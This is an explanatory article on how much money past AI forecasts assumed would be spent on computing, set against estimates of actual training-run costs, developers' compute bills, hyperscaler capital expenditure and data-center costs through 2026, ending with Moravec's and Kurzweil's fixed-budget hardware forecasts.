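# How much older AI forecasts expected to be spent on AI, and what was spent

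## What is being compared: training runs, research budgets and data centers

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence estimate when some milestone will be reached, such as a computer with the processing power of a human brain, or *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world would match the Industrial Revolution. Since the 1990s, many forecasters have started by estimating how much computation the milestone requires. That computation has to be paid for, so their forecasts also assume, explicitly or implicitly, a level of spending. As of late 2026, leaked investor documents, stock-market filings and outside estimates provide a fair amount of evidence about what developers actually paid.

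It is easy to make mistakes when comparing the old assumptions with that evidence, because "spending on AI" can mean at least four different sums: the cost of the computing used in one training run, the purchase price of the machines for that run, a developer's yearly spending on research computing, and the whole industry's yearly investment. The largest is hundreds of times the smallest, or more.

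### Compute and the money behind it

To train an AI model, a developer uses chips to perform a very large number of arithmetic operations on data, which gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Here, "training run" means the single final computation that produces a model and excludes the experiments before it. "Compute" means computing power in general.

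Forecasters care about compute partly because more of it has so reliably bought better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regularities by which a model's performance improves as its parameters and training data grow, and growing either one takes more FLOP. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, give this as their reason for studying costs at all. The other part is convenience. Nobody knows how to extrapolate research insight, but chips and dollars are things one can count. The link between them is an identity:

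*FLOP in a run = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar*

The equation holds by definition, so forecasters only have to guess the two terms on the right. The first is often called *willingness to spend*, the dollars a developer would spend on its largest training run in a given year. The second is *price-performance*. Many forecasters add a third factor for *algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, and call the resulting product *effective compute*.

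Training compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, so their annual growth factors multiply. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016, and they take price-performance to improve by 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or about 1.38-fold. Together these imply that compute grew about 3.3-fold a year. Higher spending accounts for 0.38 of the 0.52 orders of magnitude of annual growth, or nearly three quarters. The true share is probably somewhat smaller, because the 0.14 leaves out one-time gains from less precise number formats. A forecaster could therefore predict chip progress exactly and still be far off on compute by misjudging budgets.

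Some authors state growth as a yearly multiple and others as a doubling time. The doubling time in months is twelve times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of the yearly multiple. Doubling every six months is therefore growth of 4× a year, and growth of 2.4× a year is a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Small differences in the rate compound quickly. The 90 percent confidence interval around that 2.4 runs from 2.0 to 2.9, and after five years the low rate has multiplied spending by 32 and the high rate by about 205. A fair comparison also adjusts for inflation by restating both sums in the dollars of one year (Cottier and colleagues use 2023 dollars), but most of these forecasts cover only a few years, so the correction is small compared with several-fold errors.

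### The cost of one run

When a training run ends, the chips' owner can use them to train another model or serve customers, so counting their whole purchase price towards one model would overstate what that model cost. *Amortised training cost* is the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up, plus the cost of the energy.

Cottier and colleagues estimate it in steps. They begin with the price of the chips and add the rest of the server and the network that joins the servers together. They then let this hardware lose value at the pace at which newer chips make it obsolete, so that after a year it retains about 72 percent of its price. What remains is to work out how much of that loss fell within the run:

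*amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. A three-month run on new machines therefore uses up about 8 percent of their value. Electricity is a small additional cost.

For GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, this method gives $40 million for what the training consumed. Buying the hardware that trained it, which somebody has to raise the money for before training can start, would have cost $800 million. The two figures differ by a factor of 20, and spending that grows 2.4× a year takes almost three and a half years to grow twentyfold. Anyone who checks a forecast of one against data on the other will misjudge the forecast's timing by about that much.

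The purchase price is easier to estimate than the amortised cost because it depends only on the number of chips and their price. Cottier and colleagues think their purchase figures are accurate to within a factor of two for models trained on GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia sells. The uncertainty is greater for Google's in-house chips, which have never been on sale. Amortised cost also depends on chip-hours, which developers seldom publish, and its 90 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For GPT-4, that interval is $12 million to $160 million.

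There are few real bills to test such estimates against. One is for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. The project's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortised method gives $700,000 for the same run, which is 65 percent too low, and cloud rental rates give $1.5 million, which is 25 percent too low.

The other common way to price a training run is to multiply its chip-hours by what a cloud company charges per chip-hour. For the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, this rental cost is on average about twice the amortised cost, partly because developers either own their chips or negotiate private deals below the listed price. A factor of two is tolerable here because it is less than a year's growth in training costs. The method behind a figure still matters, because most of the recent figures are rental costs.

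### From FLOP to dollars

Older forecasts often state the size of a run in FLOP and give no price, so a comparison needs a conversion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this one:

*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

Peak speed is how fast the chip could run if it were never idle. For the Nvidia H800 in their calculation, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the developer gets in practice. They assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for most training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

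At full speed, one chip would perform 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so at 25 percent utilisation it performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then needs about 11.2 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, costs about $22 million. This works out to 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is the price-performance term of the identity.

The $22 million estimate could be as low as $12 million with high utilisation and cheap chips, or as high as $56 million with low utilisation and expensive chips. The FLOP count adds another factor of five of uncertainty, since Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's article, puts OpenAI's GPT-4o between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, is harder still to price, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which the chips do at low utilisation.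 Denain and Wu put that utilisation at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and at 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

The conversion between FLOP and dollars uses chip speeds and prices from the mid-2020s. A forecaster writing in 1997 or 2020 had to guess how much computation a dollar would buy by then, so a prediction can be right about FLOP and wrong about dollars, or the reverse.

### A developer's research budget

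Before a final training run, researchers run experiments at many scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that the company never releases. *R&D compute* is everything a developer spends on computing for research, including final runs. It excludes inference, the computing that answers users' requests once a model is finished. R&D compute and inference together make up the company's whole compute bill. OpenAI's bill for 2025 was split about equally between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

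The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took "multiple" to mean two, and so counted $2 billion of research compute as bought in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI added the two together to get about $5 billion of R&D compute. This total is uncertain because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter, and because it would rise to $6 billion if "multiple" meant three.

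Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch had better evidence about its cluster than about its FLOP, so it skipped the FLOP step and multiplied chips by days by price, using 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of roughly $390 million. Adding GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo, the early reasoning models and some smaller ones brings the final runs to about $500 million, a tenth of the spending on R&D compute. Even if every input for GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, under a quarter of R&D compute spending. The exact share is uncertain, but most of that spending clearly went to work other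 than final runs.

Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. When they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to disclose what they had spent on R&D compute over about a year, which was $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched these sums to the models each company released about a quarter later. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on Hailuo, a family of video models whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess; without Hailuo, it drops to 12.2 percent. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from outside firms, so its true share is probably a little lower than 12.3 percent.

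These are shares of dollars, though, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP. Experiments crash, wait in queues and leave chips idle, while engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy.

This evidence overturned an earlier rule of thumb that developing a model takes about twice the compute of its final training run. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues estimated the ratio at between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. That was reasonable given evidence such as the OPT-175B team's estimate that its total cost was roughly twice that of its largest run. The later shares imply ratios of about 10 for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and more than 4 for MiniMax. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a year's research budget also pays for ideas that never became a model. But estimating a leading developer's research budget by doubling the cost of a final run would have given a figure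 several times too low.

A company's flagship training runs and its research budget don't always grow together. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which on its own would suggest that OpenAI was cutting back. But by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to nearly double, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

When a company has not published accounts, estimates of this kind have to be pieced together from reported figures. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used a press report of $4.1 billion spent on training as the R&D figure. It estimated inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. The other 60 percent, $2.7 billion, should be the cost of serving customers.

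### Industry investment

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is the money a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Capex for the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta), is the most reliable number in this field because listed companies have to report it, but it is hard to decide what it is evidence of.

Capex is poor evidence of what an AI developer spends, because the leading independent developers mostly rent their computing hardware. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, had capex of $482 million in the first half of the year (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months was $8.945 billion, more than 18 times as much (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).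 The companies that own the machines record the matching capex, so adding Anthropic's expense to theirs would count the same chips twice. The gap between Anthropic's two figures may narrow, since Tully reports that the company has begun in some cases to buy its own chips.

Industry capex is also a poor measure of what goes into frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, but the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to weaker or openly available language models, systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. Each developer's share is often unclear even when the total is clear. Google DeepMind, for example, shares its parent company's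 chips with a cloud business and much else, and Epoch AI's estimate for it ranges from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s to about 2.5 million.

### One forecast, several verdicts

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an interviewer that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues quote this as running ahead of the historical trend. GPT-4.5 probably trained between May and September 2024. Amodei's figure is more than twice the central estimate of $390 million for that run, although the top of the range is above a billion. It is also about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute that year. A billion dollars would have been an unremarkable price for a cluster, since the hardware behind GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, was already worth $800 million.

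Amodei was talking about a single training run, so only the first comparison is fair, and it shows that his forecast was somewhat too high. A reader who had seen only the $5 billion would have thought the forecast was too low.

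## What was spent from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 for roughly $2 million. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4, the largest run on public record, for about $490 million. Developers' compute bills grew even faster than the cost of these training runs. Big cloud companies' capital expenditure started from a much higher base and grew more slowly.

| Year | Largest well-documented runs released (FLOP) | Cost of the run | OpenAI's compute bill | Anthropic's compute bill | Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
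|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (3 × 10²³) | about $2 million | – | – | about $95 billion |
| 2021 | – | – | – | – | about $128 billion |
| 2022 | – | – | – | – | about $151 billion |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵); Gemini Ultra (5 × 10²⁵) | $40 million; $30 million | – | $0.43 billion | about $147 billion |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (1–5 × 10²⁵) | roughly $20–110 million | about $7 billion | just under $3 billion | about $250 billion |
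| 2025 | GPT-4.5; Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | $390 million; $490 million | about $16 billion | about $7 billion | about $425 billion |
| 2026 | no public figures | perhaps $0.5–3 billion | $50 billion planned | about $19 billion in nine months | $720–740 billion (company guidance) |

The run costs up to 2023 are amortised costs, and those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are rental costs. Capex figures up to 2023 exclude equipment the companies obtained through finance leases, and later figures include it.

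Release dates also lag behind spending, by about seven months for GPT-4 and about five for GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 but released it in February 2025, so a forecast about "the largest run of 2024" scores very differently depending on whether the year refers to training or release.

### The largest training runs

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for its whole development, including experiments, cost $4 million. Dividing that by 2.2, their ratio of development to final run, gives a little under $2 million for the final run, close to the bill Meta logged for OPT-175B.

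Estimates of GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they count different things. OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an autumn 2025 article in Transformer. That is about 57 million chip-hours, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. The amortised estimate of $40 million works out at 70 cents per chip-hour. Stanford's 2024 AI Index used cloud rental prices and estimated that the same run cost $78 million, or $1.37 per chip-hour.

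The higher figures cover more than the final training run. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. For the four models they studied in this detail, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs, and most of the rest was pay for research staff. If those shares hold for GPT-4, its development cost roughly $140 million to $190 million in total. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which fits that total better than the cost of the final run. The $800 million is the purchase price of the machines. For a forecast about a single training run, the relevant figures are $40 million and $78 million.

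The two methods give estimates much further apart for Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million amortised and $191 million at the AI Index's rental prices. Google did not sell its TPU chips at the time, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their price. For the TPU v4, they used about $5,200, the geometric mean of an estimated manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and an estimated price of about $12,100 for a GPU of equivalent performance. Using the GPU price alone would have more than doubled the hardware cost. Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4, so it may have been the cheaper run only because Google makes its own chips. The $30 million estimate is closer to what Google paid, and the $191 million estimate is closer to what a customer without its own chips would have paid.

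Over the following year, the best-known new models were not much bigger. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI used remarks like this to estimate the model's compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so the cost and compute figures are not independent evidence. Its estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, also released in February 2025.

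xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's disclosures about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far the company had scaled up. At $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, the median cost is $490 million. A second method spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, counts the training run's share, and adds 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. This also gives $490 million, including $25 million to $62 million for electricity.

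The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods start from the same chip-hours and xAI's public statements were often vague. The chip-hours are also somewhat hard to reconcile with the run's size, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that much arithmetic in 246 million chip-hours, the H100s would have had to average about 57 percent of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, while large training runs usually reach 30 to 50 percent. The figures are consistent if xAI did some of the work in a faster 8-bit format. Otherwise, the run was probably somewhat smaller or more expensive.

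The second method resembles the amortised estimate for GPT-4, so Grok 4's amortised cost was about twelve times GPT-4's, and its cost at rental prices was about six times GPT-4's.

### How fast the runs grew

The growth rate of 2.4× a year for training costs comes from Cottier and colleagues' regression on 41 models. They started with 276 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, kept those that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of amortised cost. The date explains 58 percent of the variation, so individual models can be far from the line.

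Repeating the estimate with rental prices gives growth of 2.5× a year (90 percent interval 2.1 to 3.1, 36 models). Leaving out the models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the hardest to estimate, gives about 3× a year (2.4 to 3.7, 22 models).

Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The cost trend, combined with the usual 1.38× annual improvement in price-performance, implies growth of only 3.3×. Part of the gap exists because the samples cover different years and kinds of model. Excluding TPUs from the cost trend raises the implied growth to about 4.1×, and less precise number formats probably explain some of the remaining difference.

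Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4 gives a cruder check. Over five years, compute rose about 1,600-fold (4.2× a year) and cost rose about 270-fold (3× a year). FLOP per dollar therefore rose about sixfold, or 1.4× a year, which is close to the usual figure. The estimates for individual runs are shaky, but they are consistent with each other.

Longer training runs, rather than more hardware, account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. A run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much in rent but needs no extra chips. The purchase price of the hardware behind frontier models still grew about 2.5× a year (2.1 to 3.0), based on 40 estimates by Cottier and colleagues. They would have expected about 2× a year, given the growth in amortised cost and training time, and they attribute the difference to which models had enough data for each analysis.

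The sample used to estimate the trend ends in 2023, so later training runs are a fair test of it. Growth of 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $310 million by July 2025. Grok 4's estimated cost was about 60 percent higher, which is a modest difference given how uncertain these estimates are. At the same growth rate, the cost would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027.

Little is public about the largest training runs of 2026. In September of that year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, more than a year after its release. This probably reflects the sparse data on closed models since early 2025 more than a lack of larger runs. Extending the cost trend from GPT-4 to September 2026 gives about $850 million. Extending the compute trend from Grok 4 gives more than 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost over $3 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. The public evidence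 only narrows the cost of the largest runs to roughly half a billion to three billion dollars.

### Developers' compute bills

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI analyst Josh You. That is growth of about 4× a year. Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at 3× a year. Both companies' compute spending has grown faster than the cost of the largest training runs.

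The figures for the years in between are less certain. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on R&D compute and inference in 2024, and Epoch AI cites press reports of $16 billion for 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI in each year, which implies just under $3 billion in 2024 and somewhat more than $6 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's separate figures for Anthropic's research and inference add up to $6.8 billion, which is roughly consistent with the 2025 estimate.

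Anthropic's share prospectus removes most of the guesswork about its spending in 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Earlier press reports based on leaks had put the two quarters at about $3 billion and $6 billion. These were roughly right, which is some reassurance about the years for which there are only leaks. If fourth-quarter spending only matches the third quarter's, Anthropic will have spent almost $29 billion in 2026, more than four times what it spent in 2025.

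Some of that increase reflects higher prices. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, $5.0 billion, came under short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year deals, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In May, Epoch AI noted that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by around 30 percent that year. Anthropic's physical compute therefore probably grew less in 2026 than its spending, whereas in most earlier years a dollar bought more compute than the year before.

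The prospectus also shows that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company has agreed to pay this money over many years, so the total should not be compared with forecasts of annual spending.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers had also roughly tripled in each of the two previous years, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 17-fold over those two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million.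 These figures exclude the machines that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add another quarter.

Google and Meta do not publish separate compute bills for their AI labs, so outsiders have only estimates of their hardware. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents and Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1 million, though either figure could be off by more than half. If DeepMind had rented its chips at the prices OpenAI paid, its bill would have been of the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's. SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before it joined SpaceX, used about 615,000. It had trained the largest known model with roughly a third of the compute that OpenAI had by then.

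### Why budgets grew faster than runs

Through GPT-4, each main GPT model used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, but the model OpenAI released in summer 2025 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

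One reason was a shortage of chips. You told Transformer that an H100 does the work of about three A100s, so a run 100 times as large as GPT-4's would have occupied around 800,000 H100s for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about half that size, would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. You thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half the company's chips for three months when OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

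Making a model 100 times larger every two years requires tenfold growth a year, and no developer's stock of chips grows that fast. If a company's compute grows 4× a year, its largest training run can grow faster only by using a larger share of the company's chips each time, which cannot continue for long.

OpenAI also had better uses for the chips it had. Researchers had found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems could improve an existing model about as much as more pretraining, for a small fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment. You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which would have made another large pretraining run hard to justify. Experiments were also attractive because a better training recipe makes every later run more productive. xAI, by contrast, put more compute into Grok 4 than anyone is known to have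 put into any other model, yet Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Most of the new money went to serving users. OpenAI's inference bill rose by about $5 billion in 2025, to about $7 billion, while its R&D compute bill rose by about $4 billion. A developer pays for a final training run once, however many people use the model, but its inference bill grows with the number of users and the time the model spends reasoning. GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million to train, less than 6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill. A billion-dollar run would be 2 percent of what the company planned to spend in 2026.

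It is harder to say whether the lull in pretraining was temporary. Transformer's article argued that it was. Spending on reinforcement learning had grown quickly from a low base, but it was catching up with the cost of pretraining and could not keep growing at the same rate for much longer than a year. The big data centers then under construction would also make large runs less disruptive. Even so, You did not expect a 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run before 2027. The public record to late 2026 neither confirms nor refutes this forecast.

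### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $95 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2020, $128 billion in 2021, $151 billion in 2022, $147 billion in 2023 and $228 billion in 2024, according to their cash-flow statements, with Microsoft's June financial years shifted to calendar years. Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) also counts finance leases, which puts the 2024 total closer to $250 billion. Epoch AI says the large cloud companies' capex grew by about 70 percent in 2025, which would bring that total to about $425 billion.

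In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier and more than they spent in all of 2022. Their total for the first nine months was over $515 billion. Their guidance for the full year is about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, a total of $720–740 billion. To meet that guidance, they have to spend at least another $205 billion in the fourth quarter. Expectations for the year had risen from a little over $640 billion in January to the nearly $700 billion that Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

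The companies do not report AI spending separately, so it is hard to establish how much of this spending was on AI. Total capex does not show the start of the AI boom in 2023. It fell slightly that year, while Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled. The hyperscalers were among Nvidia's largest customers, so they must have shifted a good deal of money to AI chips from other equipment and, in Amazon's case, from warehouses.

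Amazon's accounts attribute $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter of 2026, or 65 percent, to its cloud division, AWS. Excluding the other $27.6 billion, the four companies spent about $183 billion that quarter, most of it on computing infrastructure. Some of that infrastructure runs ordinary cloud software, and Meta uses some of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Third-party estimates put Meta's split between frontier AI and recommendation systems at about even in mid-2025.

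Only part of the infrastructure money goes to chips. Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment and 35 percent on data centers, which can last for decades. Axios reports that some of the industry's capital spending also goes to future capacity, such as data center leases and power contracts, and to the upkeep of existing systems.

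The four-company total is too low in other respects. It leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the specialist cloud companies that rent out GPUs. This is one reason Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide AI capex for 2026 is higher, at close to $1 trillion a year. The total can also leave out buildings that a hyperscaler rents. Meta, for example, has a 20 percent stake in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. The worldwide estimate is the better comparison for forecasts of total investment in AI, but the four-company series is more useful for measuring growth because it is based on published accounts.

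### Data centers

A typical AI data center with one gigawatt of power capacity costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning one. OpenAI's $16 billion in bills for 2025 gives a rough idea of what such a data center earns. It comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt if the company's capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts, halfway between its levels at the start and end of the year. At that price, the owner would recover the initial cost in a little over three years.

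The largest data center known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It had about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, somewhat less per gigawatt than is typical, perhaps because Amazon uses chips of its own design there. It had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. The cluster that trained GPT-4 was equivalent to a little over 8,000, so New Carlisle had more than 80 times the computing power for about 44 times the price. By November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents there.

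In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

The known training runs are far below the physical limit. New Carlisle alone could supply about 1.5 billion H100-hours in three months. At $2 an hour, a training run using all of them would cost $3 billion, six times the estimated cost of Grok 4. Anthropic would have to take those chips away from its customers and experiments for those three months.

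## Moravec and Kurzweil: forecasts with a fixed computer budget

The best-known hardware forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain, chose a price for that computer, usually $1,000, and extended the historical fall in computing prices to find when that amount would buy it. Because the budget is fixed, the forecast date depends only on price-performance, and a rise or fall in AI spending does not change it.

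### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

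Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could already perform a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because physicists had better uses for them. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when the world had plenty of cheap real ones. He thought a humanlike computer would make economic sense only when it cost less than a human, which he took to mean about $1,000, and he expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030. The paper therefore gives two dates for sufficiently powerful hardware, about 2008 on a supercomputer budget and the 2020s on a budget of about $1,000.

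Moravec had once assumed a far larger budget. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he judged that the standard AI computer was up to a million times too slow. In the essay's 1978 version, a machine almost as powerful cost about $1,000 in parts, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would reduce the cost of human equivalence to $1 million.

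In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled how his predicted dates had slipped. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the hardware in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear that no such effort would happen, so he assumed AI would use the kind of supercomputer that weapons laboratories bought, and that this would take about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he based his forecasts on machines an ordinary buyer could afford. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach the same power by 2030.

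Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose 100-fold, while the computer budget he assumed fell by a factor of more than a million. If computing prices fall at a steady rate, the smaller budget accounts for about three quarters of the delay these two changes cause.

The hardware that *Mind Children* forecast arrived six years early and cost less than expected. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and got more than 10 trillion operations per second, the figure in the book. By then Moravec had raised tenfold his estimate of the computing power needed. He also noted that supercomputers in this class were not available for robotics.

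### Kurzweil's price curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In line with his predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected supercomputers to reach this level by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020. A formula in the same 2001 essay gives 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy this much computing power. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), also gives 2023.

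| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Price of the computer | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Moravec, 1978 | about 10¹² | $1 million | about 1988 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million; $1,000 | before 2010; by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | tens of millions of dollars; $1,000 | about 2008; 2020s |
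| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | a supercomputer; $1,000 | 2010; 2020–2023 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 |

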